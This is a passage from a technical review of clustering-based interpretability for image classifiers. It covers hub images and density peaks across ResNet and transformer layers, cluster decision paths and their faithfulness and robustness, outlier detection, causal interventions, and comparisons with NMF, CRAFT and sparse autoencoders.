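where $c$ runs over the three colour channels and $p_{c,v}$ is the share of pixels with value $v$ in that channel. An image of a single colour has an entropy of 0, and one that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1. If all 256 possible values were equally common, the entropy would be 8. The average entropy of an image's neighbours was especially low at layer 34, so simple images were indeed overrepresented among them.

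Doimo and colleagues found that the activation vectors in these layers lie roughly on a high-dimensional sphere, with a few simple images near the centre. Two random points on a sphere of radius 1 with very many dimensions are about 1.41 apart, but each is only 1 from the centre. An image near the centre is therefore closer to most images than those images are to one another.

Hubs are a reason to be cautious when using nearest neighbours to interpret clusters in early and middle layers. Photographs of a dog and a lorry may both have an image of a dark blob on a grey background as a near neighbour, although they have little in common with it or with each other.

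### A possible explanation for the scarcity of early clusters

A single density peak in early layers would explain why Bäuerle and colleagues found few clusters there, because HDBSCAN would find few separate groups in a single cloud of points. Their own conjecture that images combine simple features in many different ways is also consistent with a single peak. If it is right, activation vectors should vary in many independent directions, and the intrinsic dimension of ResNet-152 reaches its maximum around layer 34.

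Hub images may also explain which early clusters do appear. The pictures cut out on white backgrounds, which formed clusters in an early layer of Inception V3, have large uniform areas, as hub images do. Perhaps only simple images are similar enough to form dense groups in early layers.

This link between the two studies is an inference, since they used different networks and prepared the activations differently. Bäuerle and colleagues usually reduced each map to its mean and rescaled every unit. Doimo and colleagues kept the full maps, so position still affected the distances they measured.

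One of Doimo and colleagues' own results suggests that pooling matters a great deal. Between layers 151 and 152, ResNet-152 only averages each 7-by-7 map, yet this raised the overlap with the neighbours at the output from 0.35 to 0.73. If they had averaged the maps at every layer, the classes might have appeared earlier and less abruptly.

The two methods also detect groups of different sizes. Bäuerle and colleagues accepted clusters of five images. Doimo and colleagues estimated density from the distance to the 30th neighbour, which a tight group of five images hardly affects. A layer could therefore have one density peak by their method and contain dozens of small HDBSCAN clusters.

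Doimo's thesis shows how much this choice can matter. He repeated the pixel analysis with a method that chooses a suitable number of neighbours for each image, averaging between 3 and 20. The number of peaks rose from 4 to 49, although most of the new ones contained only a few images. However, AlexNet and VGG-19 still had a single peak throughout most of their convolutional layers with this more sensitive method, so the early peak is probably not just an effect of using 30 neighbours.

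Doimo applied the same sensitive method to an untrained ResNet-152 and found roughly 50 to 100 peaks at every layer he examined. The trained network had fewer peaks than this in its first two groups of blocks and far more in its last layers, so training seems to remove structure from the early layers as well as create it in the late ones.

### Abrupt clusters and gradual information

The earlier layers do useful work even though class clusters appear late. Doimo tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples to predict an image's class from one layer's activations. In ResNet-152, the probes' accuracy on the 300 classes rose almost steadily from layer to layer. Their accuracy at telling animals from objects stopped improving around layer 124, well before the network's last blocks.

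A probe can use labels to find a dividing line through a single dense cloud of activations. Information about classes can therefore build up gradually over a hundred layers, even if gaps between the groups appear only in the last nine.

The change also looks more gradual by other measures. Linear centred kernel alignment, for example, compares the overall arrangement of the images in two layers rather than their nearest neighbours. By this measure, the layers of ResNet-152 become steadily more similar to the output from early in the network. When Doimo and colleagues used a version that gives more weight to nearby images, the late jump reappeared.

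How abruptly the clusters change also depends on the images. Doimo and colleagues trained ResNet-152 on simpler datasets too, and found a sharp jump only for ImageNet. On MNIST, the class overlap was already 0.78 for the raw pixels and reached 1 by layer 34. CIFAR-10 lay between the two, with a smoother rise that began earlier than on ImageNet. With ten classes, the overlap starts higher because even random neighbours would share a label about 10% of the time, and the classes form less of a hierarchy. The gradual sequence from animals to animal heads to dogs in the small CIFAR-10 network is therefore compatible with the abrupt change in ResNet-152.

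### Vision transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2016. In his thesis, Doimo applied the same density method to a 24-block vision transformer trained to recognise ImageNet classes. He used the activations of the transformer's class token, an extra list of 1,024 numbers that the network processes along with the image patches and uses to produce its answer.

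The change was more gradual in this network. The class overlap had reached about 0.4 by block 12, levelled off at about 0.58 between blocks 15 and 19, and ended at 0.75. After block 7, two clusters had already split off, one of 7,000 images (80% animals) and one of 11,000 (90% animals), while 40,000 other images still lay in one large mixed peak. Between blocks 13 and 18, 16% of the images belonged to more than 150 smaller clusters. Nearly all of these contained only animals or only objects, and many matched single classes.

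The comparison with ResNet-152 isn't quite fair, because the class token has no map of positions. The ResNet's activations included such maps until its last averaging step, and those maps could have hidden groups that formed earlier.

The networks also differed at the output, even when their class overlaps were similar:

| Network | Class overlap | Density peaks | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
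| VGG-19 | 0.80 | 280 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.83 | 354 | About 0.55 |
| Vision transformer | 0.75 | About 605 | About 0.55 |

VGG-19 has about as many peaks as classes, but almost two-thirds of its images lie in large peaks that contain several classes. The transformer has twice as many peaks as classes because it splits many classes into smaller clusters. Counting only the peaks would make VGG-19 seem to separate the classes best.

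More recent work suggests that not all transformers change gradually. In *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, Krishna Kumar (2025) measured how far images of one class spread around their average in ViT-Base, a 12-layer transformer. The spread fell sharply in the final layers. The paper also compared how well linear probes could predict the class from each layer. ViT-Base changed sharply around layer 8, while the 24-layer ViT-Large changed more gradually until about layer 18. Doimo's transformer was as deep as ViT-Large, which may explain some of the difference. However, layers 8 and 18 are at similar relative depths, 67% and 75% of the total.

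*From Colors to Classes* (2025), which labels single units rather than clustering images, reports that vision transformers also extract features hierarchically, which is consistent with the order found in convolutional networks. The evidence for a progression from simple properties to classes is therefore stronger than the evidence for how quickly it happens across layers.

### Networks trained without class labels

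The late formation of class clusters may partly reflect the training task, since a classifier has to separate the classes by its last layer. Image GPT (iGPT) is a transformer that learned without labels to predict the pixels of an image one after another. In Doimo's analysis, iGPT's class overlap rose to 0.35 around layer 20, then fell to zero at the output. Its density peaks never matched the 300 classes, although most of the medium-sized clusters contained almost only animals or almost only objects.

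A network that has to output pixels does not need to keep images of one class together in its last layers, so its most interpretable clusters are likely to be in the middle. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) also used neighbourhood overlap with 30 neighbours to study transformers trained on ImageNet, and found that the general trend did not depend on the number of neighbours.

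DINOv2 also learned from images without labels, but its designers wanted its final activations to be useful for many other tasks. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) paired different images from the same ImageNet class and tested whether pairs whose first images had similar activations had second images that were similar too. Its measure, information imbalance, is near 0 if similarity between the first images predicts similarity between the second images, and near 1 if it does not. In DINOv2, it fell steadily through the network to about 0.35 near the last layer. In a large version of iGPT, it was lowest in the middle layers.

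*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) compared activations between layers on 5,000 images and found that they changed more smoothly in the middle layers of DINOv2 than in those of a transformer trained with labels. This suggests that the abrupt change is less typical of DINOv2, but the comparison measured how activations change rather than when clusters form.

The evidence for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, is less direct. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that the accuracy of linear probes rises smoothly over the layers of a model with seven billion weights. Probe accuracy also rose smoothly in ResNet-152, but its class clusters appeared abruptly, so the smooth rise in DINOv3 doesn't show whether its clusters form gradually or abruptly. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) uses a measure based on nearest neighbours, which concerns the meaning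 of nouns rather than image classes. The measure improved from the middle layers onwards in two DINOv3 models, but mainly at the last layer in a third.

Clusters may also reflect different kinds of properties at different depths. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) compared DINOv2 and iGPT with two classifiers, a vision transformer and ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network). In the classifiers, similarity in simple properties such as colours and edges mattered less and less in later layers. DINOv2 preserved these properties through its last layers, along with information about what the image shows. If a late layer of a classifier groups images of red cars together, the grouping is therefore more likely to be based on the object than on the colour, while in DINOv2 it could plausibly be based on both.

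## Does the sequence of clusters explain the network's decision?

Each layer of a network can have its own set of clusters, so an image belongs to one cluster at every layer. If the cluster centre nearest to an image is number 2 at the first of three layers, number 5 at the second and number 1 at the third, the image's cluster path is 2→5→1. The numbers are arbitrary labels, so cluster 2 at one layer has no connection with cluster 2 at the next.

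The path reduces thousands of activations to three numbers that a person can follow. It's harder to tell whether the path also explains the network's answer, because a path and an answer can occur together without one producing the other.

### The first decision paths

*PathFinder* (İrsoy and Alpaydın, 2022) introduced these sequences as "decision paths". It builds on Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which finds the training images with the most similar activations at each layer and checks whether their labels agree. That method has to store the activations of every training image, while a cluster path needs only the cluster centres.

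Their first example was a small MNIST network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, which classified 99.25% of test digits correctly. They ran k-means with 30 clusters on the second convolutional layer and 15 on the fully connected one. They left out the first convolutional layer because they expected it to contain only basic filters. Each path ends with the digit the network returns.

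Four paths cover 97.3% of the training images of a 0. Each starts in a different cluster, which corresponds to a style of writing the digit, and all four then pass through the same cluster in the fully connected layer. Most digits have two or three main paths. A few images take unusual paths, such as through a cluster that consists mostly of 6s, although the network finally labels them 0. Each of the unusual paths that İrsoy and Alpaydın list covers less than 0.2% of the images.

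They also trained a network to predict CelebA's 40 face attributes. Most images that the network labels "hat" pass through one cluster in the fully connected layer. That cluster receives images from many clusters in the previous layer, one of which contains faces turned slightly to the right, with and without hats. The label "rosy cheeks" has two main clusters in the fully connected layer, whose faces differ in hair colour. So a path can reflect a difference between images that doesn't change the label.

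The same method works on networks that process a sequence step by step, with time steps in place of layers. In a network that takes pen movements as input, unfinished 2s, 3s and 7s begin in one cluster because they share a rounded stroke at the top right. The 7s leave once the downward stroke distinguishes them, and the 3s separate from the 2s later. A digit's path through the clusters shows when the network has received enough of the digit to tell it from the others.

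### Four measures of a path

İrsoy and Alpaydın judged their paths by looking at the images. Kroeger and Bindschaedler kept the basic method and added four measures. They assume that if two images have the same path, the network processes them through the same intermediate concepts and treats them similarly.

**Complexity** is the number of possible paths:

$$\Omega = \prod_{l=1}^{L} K_l$$

where $L$ is the number of clustered layers and $K_l$ the number of clusters at layer $l$. Five clusters at each of four layers give 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 possible paths.

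**Weighted purity** measures whether the images on a path have the same class label:

$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\gamma} n_\gamma \cdot \frac{\max_j n_{\gamma,j}}{n_\gamma}$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, $n_\gamma$ the number on path $\gamma$, and $n_{\gamma,j}$ the number of those with label $j$. If one path has nine blond people and one brown-haired person, and another has six bald and four grey-haired people, the purity is (9 + 6)/20 = 0.75. A path with a single image has a purity of 1, so purity tends to rise as the number of paths grows, even if the extra clusters are meaningless.

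**Path agreement** measures how much the paths change when someone alters the images:

$$\text{PA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 - \frac{d(P_i,P_i')}{L}\right)$$

where $P_i$ is the path of image $i$, $P_i'$ is its path after the change, and $d$ counts the layers at which they differ. If 2→5→1 becomes 2→3→1, the agreement is 2/3.

**Faithfulness** is the share of the network's answers that a second program can recover from the paths alone. The program is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each ask a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the image is in cluster 2 at the first layer. The commonest answer among the trees is the prediction. The forest receives each path as a list of zeros and ones. With three clusters per layer, the path 0→2→1 becomes 1,0,0, 0,0,1, 0,1,0. After training the forest on some of the images, the researchers test it on the others:

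$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[g(P_i) = \hat y_i\big]$$

Here $n$ counts only the test images, $g(P_i)$ is the forest's prediction and $\hat y_i$ is the network's answer, whether or not it is correct. The term in the sum is 1 if the prediction and the answer match and 0 if they don't.

### What the hair-colour paths predict

For their main test, Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a network to sort CelebA photographs into bald, black, blond, brown and grey hair. It classified about 87% of the test photographs correctly. They then clustered the activations for 10,000 training photographs at four layers: the output of the last convolutional block, two fully connected layers and the final layer. With five clusters at every layer, the photographs followed only 131 different paths, and the 40 most common paths covered about 93% of the photographs.

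| Layers the forest could use | Clusters in the final layer | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 5 | 71% |
| Three earlier layers only | – | 78% |
| All four | 5 | 81% |
| All four | 10 | 88% |
| All four | 15 | About 90% |

The score stopped improving beyond 15 final clusters. Kroeger and Bindschaedler attribute this to the information lost when a cluster number replaces an activation vector.

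The final layer, however, consists of the network's five outputs, one for each hair colour, and the network's answer is the label with the largest output. Clustering these outputs roughly reproduces the answer that the forest has to predict.

The copy is rough because k-means groups output vectors by distance, not by which output is largest. For example, if the only outputs are black and brown hair, (3.0, 2.8) and (2.8, 3.0) are only 0.28 apart but give different answers, while (3.0, 2.8) and (9.0, 2.8) are 6 apart and give the same answer.

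With more clusters, fewer of them contain photographs with different answers. Given enough clusters and photographs, the forest could recover nearly every answer from the final layer, regardless of what happened in earlier layers. The rise from 81% to 90% is therefore weak evidence about what happens inside the network.

The 78% from the three earlier layers is more informative, since those clusters don't contain the answer directly. How impressive it is depends on how common each hair colour is. If the network answered "black" for 40% of the photographs, a forest could score 40% without using the paths, by always predicting "black". The last of the three layers is also only one weighted sum away from the outputs.

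Even a very high score wouldn't show how the network reached its answers. The network classified 90% of its training photographs correctly, so a program that returned each photograph's CelebA label would match the network about 90% of the time, as often as the best cluster paths do. But the network doesn't receive the label when it classifies a photograph, so the label can't be part of its calculation.

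### Reading the photographs on a path

Kroeger and Bindschaedler also looked at the photographs on six paths. Two of the paths for grey hair differ only at the first clustered layer. Path 2→1→2→4 contains men and women in pictures with yellow and pink tints, while 1→1→2→4 contains men with dark grey hair in formal suits. One misclassified photograph on the second path looks like the others on that path, and they conclude that clothing and hair shade very likely guided the network's decision.

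The paths are weak evidence for the part about clothing, because they separate at the first layer but join at the second and lead to the same answer. Later layers may still preserve the difference within a cluster, but the paths don't show that putting a suit on someone would change the predicted hair colour.

Paths can be more useful for finding errors. Path 4→0→0→2 contains mostly dark-blond women against warm, earth-coloured backgrounds, and the network classified several people labelled "brown" on this path as "blond". Path 3→0→0→2 contains platinum-blond people against black or white backgrounds, and the displayed photographs include no errors. The researchers suggest that the warm backgrounds may have caused the mistakes, but hair colour could also explain them, because dark blond is closer to brown than platinum is.

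Some apparent errors may be labeling mistakes. The network predicted "brown" hair for a path of men in business clothes with short, dark hair. Five of them have hair labeled "black", although they look much like the rest.

### Noise, rotation and shifts

To test how stable the paths are, Kroeger and Bindschaedler added random noise to 1,000 validation photographs and compared path agreement with what they call accuracy. This seems to mean the share of the network's answers that stay the same, because their table of rotations and shifts lists 100% accuracy for unaltered photographs, although the network gets only 86% of validation photographs right.

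At a noise level of 0.1, at least 97% of cluster assignments and 99% of answers stayed the same. At 0.25, the figures were 90% and 93%. At 0.5 and above, agreement fell below 40% and accuracy dropped to 73%. The researchers conclude that the clusters change before the answers do, so a drop in path agreement could be an early warning.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable. With four layers, an agreement of 90% could mean that 10% of the photographs changed cluster at every layer or that 40% changed cluster at only one layer. A photograph near the border between two clusters can also cross it after a tiny change in its activations. A better test of the warning would be whether the photographs whose paths change first are also the first to be classified differently as the noise increases.

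Small geometric changes affected the paths more than the answers:

| Change to the photograph | Path agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 10° | 91.6% | 96.3% |
| Scaling by up to 10% | 90.8% | 95.5% |
| Shift by up to 5% | 80.6% | 91.1% |
| All three | 77.4% | 90.4% |

According to the paper's text, rotation by 10° with maximum scaling lowers the result to 78%, but its table gives 87.2% for that combination. The table lists 78.0% for a shift of up to 5% with maximum scaling and no rotation.

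The shift is at most about three pixels in these 64-by-64 photographs. It probably matters so much because the first clustered layer has no pooling, so its clusters depend on position. If every photograph changed cluster at that layer alone, agreement would be 75%. Averaging the maps before clustering might make the paths much more stable.

### Paths through an ImageNet transformer

Kroeger and Bindschaedler then applied the method to a vision transformer with twelve blocks, using 150,000 ImageNet pictures. They clustered only three blocks and the output layer to limit the number of possible paths to 20 × 20 × 20 × 100 = 800,000. 28,712 of these paths occurred. The 100 most common paths covered 17% of the pictures, and the 1,000 most common covered 47%.

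The pictures followed 28,712 paths, or 3.6% of the possible total, though 150,000 pictures could have followed at most 19%. If the pictures had spread evenly and at random, they would have followed about 137,000 paths, so they are concentrated on relatively few. However, studying the thousand most common paths would still leave out 53% of the pictures, which are spread over more than 27,000 other paths with about three pictures on each.

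The researchers named the clusters using GPT-4o-mini, a language model that accepts images. They showed it groups of pictures whose paths differ at only one layer and asked it to describe what distinguishes each group in one to three words. The labels included "Cool blue hues" and "Objects on white backdrop" for the first block, "Clear-sky backdrop" and "Natural perches" for a later block, and "Spindly legged spiders" for the output.

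These labels are easy to understand, but some are too broad to be useful. The researchers show two complete paths that both begin with "forms", "shapes" and "light", which could describe almost any photograph. The instructions require a label for every group, so the model has to produce one even if the pictures have nothing visible in common. The instruction to avoid category names favours descriptions of colour, texture and composition.

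A label may also fit only part of a cluster. For example, "cool blue hues" comes from pictures that share the rest of their path, and pictures in the same first-block cluster that follow other paths may look different. Testing the label on new pictures, as Laina and colleagues did with human descriptions, could show whether it fits the whole cluster.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

A classifier returns one of its labels even for an image unlike anything in its training data. Kroeger and Bindschaedler therefore tested whether rare paths can identify such images. They used networks trained on CelebA, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers) and tested each on seven kinds of outlier, including random noise, photographs from the other collections and a set called Random Images.

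This detector uses a different kind of clustering. It reduces each layer's activation vector to six numbers: its maximum, minimum, mean, variance, skewness and length. A Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as overlapping rounded clouds, then assigns the image to a cluster at that layer. If the six numbers would be very unusual for that cluster, the detector replaces the cluster number with −1. Finally, it looks up the share of training images that had the same whole path and flags the image if that share is below a threshold.

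The table compares this detector with the best result from three other methods. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random familiar image as more typical than a random outlier. The last two columns show the share of outliers that a detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar images.

| Training images | AUROC, cluster paths | AUROC, best other method | Outliers accepted, cluster paths | Outliers accepted, best other method |
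|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.97 | 0.94 | 7% | 25% |
| SVHN | 0.97 | 0.96 | 6% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 7% | 65% |

These are strong results, but they don't show that clusters of whole activation vectors detect outliers well. The detector measures how strong and uneven the activations are, not which units produce them. For example, the vectors (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.9) have the same six summary numbers, although different units are active.

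A single unusual layer may also matter more than the sequence of clusters. In the published algorithm, the training paths seem to contain no −1, so any path with a −1 would be one that never occurred in training. The program would then flag the image, whatever its clusters in the other layers.

Another reason for caution is that the researchers chose the number of clusters using 10,000 pictures from a collection of 300,000 random images, and the Random Images test set comes from the same collection. This directly affects only one of the seven outlier sets. Even if the detector scored a perfect 1.0 on that set, its overall average of 0.97 would mean it averaged 0.965 on the other six. But a fair test would use a collection that wasn't used to choose the settings.

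### From correlation to intervention

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain why evidence of this kind can't establish a cause. They write about language models, but the argument applies to any network. They distinguish three kinds of claim, each needing stronger evidence than the one before: that A and B occur together, that changing A changes B, and that changing A would have changed B in one particular case. If a program can predict an answer from a layer's activations, the layer contains information about the answer, but the network may not use that information.

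For example, suppose an early layer responds to both pale hair and pale backgrounds, which often occur together in portraits. The background might determine a photograph's cluster at the next layer while the hair determines the network's answer. The path would then predict the answer well, but changing the background would change the path without changing the answer. In their experiment with coloured patches, Kroeger and Bindschaedler intervened by changing the pictures rather than the activations. The experiment showed that the network relied on the patch, but it did not show that the patch affected the decision through the difference between two clusters.

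Activation patching intervenes inside the network. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) explains that most studies of this kind restore or transplant an internal component and check whether a particular behaviour returns. Transplanting a whole layer's activations from another image would be useless for testing a cluster path. In a plain chain of layers, the rest of the network would receive the same input as it did for that other image, so it would produce the same output.

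A more useful experiment would change only what distinguishes two clusters. If an image with activation vector $a$ belongs to cluster A, the researcher could move it towards cluster B:

$$a' = a + \mu_B - \mu_A$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the cluster centres. With centres (4, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 2), an image at (3.5, 1.2, 0.3) moves to (0.5, 1.2, 2.3). The second unit keeps its value because the centres don't differ there. The remaining layers then process the new vector as usual.

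If the difference between clusters A and B matters, the later clusters and the answer should shift towards those typical of B. Any large enough disturbance can alter an answer, so a change of the same size in a random direction should have less effect. If the answer doesn't change, the difference between A and B may be a by-product at that layer. A shift towards B wouldn't prove that people had named the clusters correctly, because moving from "warm background" to "pale background" could also change the units that respond to hair.

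Several studies intervene on related kinds of cluster, though none tests a complete cluster path in an image classifier. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) clusters image regions at each layer. It then calculates whether a small step towards a concept at one layer would bring the activations at a later layer closer to another concept's centre. In a VGG-16, this linked wheels and asphalt to a later concept of a wheel on the road. Such a link is better evidence than finding the two clusters on the same path, because it comes from the network's own calculation. But it describes the effect of very small changes, and large changes may have different effects. The researchers also test concepts directly by suppressing them one at a time while the network runs.

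*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) describes an experiment on the clusters of image patches that belong to a single neuron. Inserting a patch from the same cluster raised the neuron's activation by an average of 0.15, relative to its typical range. Patches from the neuron's other cluster or from an unrelated neuron lowered it, and a matching patch placed elsewhere in the image had almost no effect. This is evidence that the clusters correspond to something that affects the neuron, but it doesn't show that they affect the network's final answer.

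*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) describes a more direct test of this question for language models. The test strengthens or weakens the direction associated with a cluster of possible text continuations inside the model, then measures whether the model's preference for those continuations changes. This checks whether the direction is a cause of that preference or a by-product.

In *ADAG* (2026), researchers switched off clusters of neurons in a language model one at a time. For one prompt, the model gave the answer "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Removing most clusters had little effect on the top answers, but removing the one labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced that probability to 52.7%, and removing one for capital cities changed the top answer to "Texas". A meaningful label is therefore not enough to show that a cluster has a large effect on the answer by itself. A cluster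 with little effect alone may still matter in combination, since other clusters may perform the same function.

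## How does clustering compare with matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders?

Clustering puts each image in at most one group per layer. If a photograph shows a dog, grass and snow, clustering groups it by one of these or by their combination. Matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders can represent all three separately, because they describe each activation vector as a sum of several concepts.

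### An image with two concepts

Suppose a layer has three units, and each concept in a picture adds a fixed vector to the activations:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Snow | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A picture of a dog on grass has the activation vector (2, 3, 1). If the dog, grass and snow vectors are also the centres of three k-means clusters, the picture is 2.24 from both the dog and grass centres and 3.32 from the snow centre. K-means therefore assigns it to either the dog or the grass cluster, and a tiny change in the activations could reverse the choice. If it is assigned to the dog cluster, the difference between the picture and the cluster centre is (0, 2, 1), which is the grass vector, so the cluster number contains no information about the grass.

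A fourth centre at (2, 3, 1) would fit this picture, but a dog on snow would need another. Three concepts can occur in seven combinations, and each further concept roughly doubles that number. A sum of concept vectors needs only one vector per concept. These vectors are concept directions, because a larger multiple of one means more of the same concept.

Real networks may not add concepts together exactly. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) uses the term "linear representation hypothesis" for the assumption that they add them approximately.

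### One formula with different constraints

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that several methods of finding concepts solve the same problem:

$$\min_{Z,\,D}\ \lVert A - ZD \rVert_F^2$$

Here $A$ is the table of activations, with one row per image. $D$ is the dictionary, with one concept direction per row. $Z$ contains the coefficients, which give the amount of each concept in each image. The double bars with an $F$ and a square stand for the sum of all squared differences between the real activations and the approximation. For a single image $i$, the approximation is

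$$a_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{K} z_{ij}\, d_j$$

where $d_j$ is direction $j$ and $K$ is the number of directions. The methods differ mainly in which coefficients they allow:

| Method | Coefficients allowed for each image | Dog on grass |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | A single 1, the rest 0 | (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0) |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | Anything from 0 upwards | (1, 1, 0) |
| Sparse autoencoder | Only a few above 0 | (1, 1, 0) |

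If image $i$ has its only 1 in column $c$, the sum reduces to $d_c$ and the squared error is $\lVert a_i - d_c \rVert^2$. Added up over all images, this error is the inertia that k-means minimises. Because the coefficient has to be exactly 1, k-means can't represent that one dog activates the units twice as strongly as another.

HDBSCAN doesn't fit the formula, because it doesn't try to approximate the activations.

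Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) also requires every entry in the dictionary to be zero or more. Concepts can then only add, which tends to produce directions for parts of a picture. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions to be at right angles and allows negative coefficients, so it can describe a picture as "some dog minus some snow", which is harder to interpret.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that calculates the coefficients in one step and then rebuilds the activations from them:

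$$z = \sigma(aW + b), \qquad \hat a = zD$$

$W$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ sets most of the results to zero. The TopK version, for example, keeps only a fixed number of the largest values. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $D$ to bring $\hat a$ close to $a$. The dictionary usually has more directions than the layer has units. Training uses small batches, so it can handle far more data than the usual NMF programs.

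How well each method can fit the data depends partly on its constraints. Activations are never negative after ReLU, so k-means centres aren't either. Every k-means solution is therefore also a permitted NMF solution, so the best NMF solution with the same number of directions fits at least as well as k-means.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues measured the difference on ten ImageNet classes, using a ResNet-50's activations just before the final layer:

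| Method | Relative error | Share of coefficients that are 0 | Change in directions between subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |

They favour NMF as a compromise between the other two. But k-means also looks reasonable from the table, since it had the most stable directions and lost only a moderate amount of accuracy. The 95% implies 20 directions per class, so an average picture had about 11 NMF concepts at once, which is a lot for a person to read.

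### Locating a concept inside the picture

Cutting up the pictures before clustering solves part of the problem. Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE; Ghorbani and colleagues, 2019) divides each picture of a class into segments of several sizes. According to *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), ACE then enlarges each segment to the network's input size, fills the space around it with a baseline value, and clusters the resulting activations. The dog and the grass in one photograph can therefore be in different clusters, so the objection that one image can contain several concepts applies mainly to clustering whole images.

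ACE also removes clusters that look like outliers, such as those whose segments all come from one picture. This made the explanations easier for human subjects to interpret. Fel, Picard and colleagues object that the clean-up may discard useful information and that the filled-in surroundings may distort the activations. Each segment also belongs to only one cluster, although a patch of fur can be both brown and curly.

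CRAFT replaces the segments with rectangular crops and the clustering with NMF. It starts from all the pictures that the network assigns to a class, including those it misclassifies, because the aim is to explain how the network represents the class. It enlarges the crops, averages each unit's map and factorises the activations. It can then calculate the coefficients for any complete picture by finding the non-negative mixture of directions that best fits the picture's activations.

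For the class "chain saw", CRAFT found directions that seemed to correspond to the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. A heatmap shows where each concept appears. When a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel, the two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants. People in ski pants often appear in pictures of snow shovels.

If a concept is hard to understand, the program takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. This is meant to separate ideas that the later layer has merged.

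CRAFT also estimates how much each concept affects the answer. The program multiplies every coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and runs the rest of the network. It repeats this many times and calculates the total Sobol index of each concept:

$$S_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid m_{\sim j})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

where $y$ is the score for the class and $m_{\sim j}$ stands for the random multipliers of all concepts except $j$. The numerator is the variation that remains, on average, when only concept $j$ can change. If the dog coefficient contributes up to 3 points to the score and the grass coefficient up to 1, and the two simply add, their indices are 9/10 and 1/10.

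This step matters because a direction can be necessary for rebuilding the activations without affecting the decision. Fel, Boutin and colleagues give the example of grass in pictures of St Bernards. When the grass and the dog have separate coefficients, a researcher can easily test this by reducing the grass and leaving the dog unchanged. K-means gives each image only one coefficient, so setting it to zero removes the dog along with the grass.

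Fel, Picard and colleagues tested whether CRAFT helps people predict a network's behaviour. In such a test, participants study a few pictures together with the network's answers and an explanation of each, then predict its answers to new pictures. CRAFT significantly improved their predictions in two of three scenarios. In other experiments, participants found the sub-concepts from earlier layers more coherent than the original concept. The prediction test is more demanding than asking people to name an explanation, because an explanation can be easy to name but useless for prediction.

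Kroeger and Bindschaedler compared CRAFT with their cluster paths on the CelebA hair-colour network. For blond hair, CRAFT's six most important concepts were hair highlights, warm orange hues, dark backgrounds, yellow hues, pink hues and black backgrounds. The two main blond paths also differ in scene colours. For bald people, CRAFT's concepts were yellow walls and dark backgrounds, while the paths separated men in suits from a more mixed group in softer, warmer light.

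Kroeger and Bindschaedler conclude that the methods are complementary because CRAFT locates and ranks the cues, while the paths group whole pictures by how the network processes them. To make the comparison fairer, they chose CRAFT's settings using measures such as agreement between two runs. However, they compared the results by eye and did not measure which method better predicted the network's mistakes.

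A simpler method locates concepts in one picture at a time. In *Clustering for Explainability*, Lambert, Soni and colleagues (2024) clustered the 2,048 maps that the last layer of a ResNet-50 variant produces for a picture, grouping maps with high activations in similar places. Adding up the maps in a cluster gives a heatmap. To measure a cluster's importance, they set its maps to zero and calculated the percentage by which the probability of the correct class fell. A fall from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, gives an importance of 75%. But the method forms new clusters for every picture, so cluster 3 may show something different in each one.

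### Better reconstruction, less stable concepts

Research on vision models has since moved towards sparse autoencoders. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained them on activations from five networks, including DINOv2 and a ResNet-50. They used all of ImageNet and, for DINOv2, a separate activation vector for each image patch, which gave more than 250 million vectors per pass through the data.

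Using patches and thousands of directions reveals details that grouping whole images would probably miss. In DINOv2, one direction responded to the shadows of dogs, another to the edges of petals, and a third to barbers but not their clients.

The main weakness is that the directions change from run to run. Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained each autoencoder four times on the same activations, changing only the random seed. They matched the directions from two runs as well as possible and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs, so identical dictionaries would score 1. For DINOv2 with 2,000 directions, they report:

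| Method | Variation in activations explained | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 |
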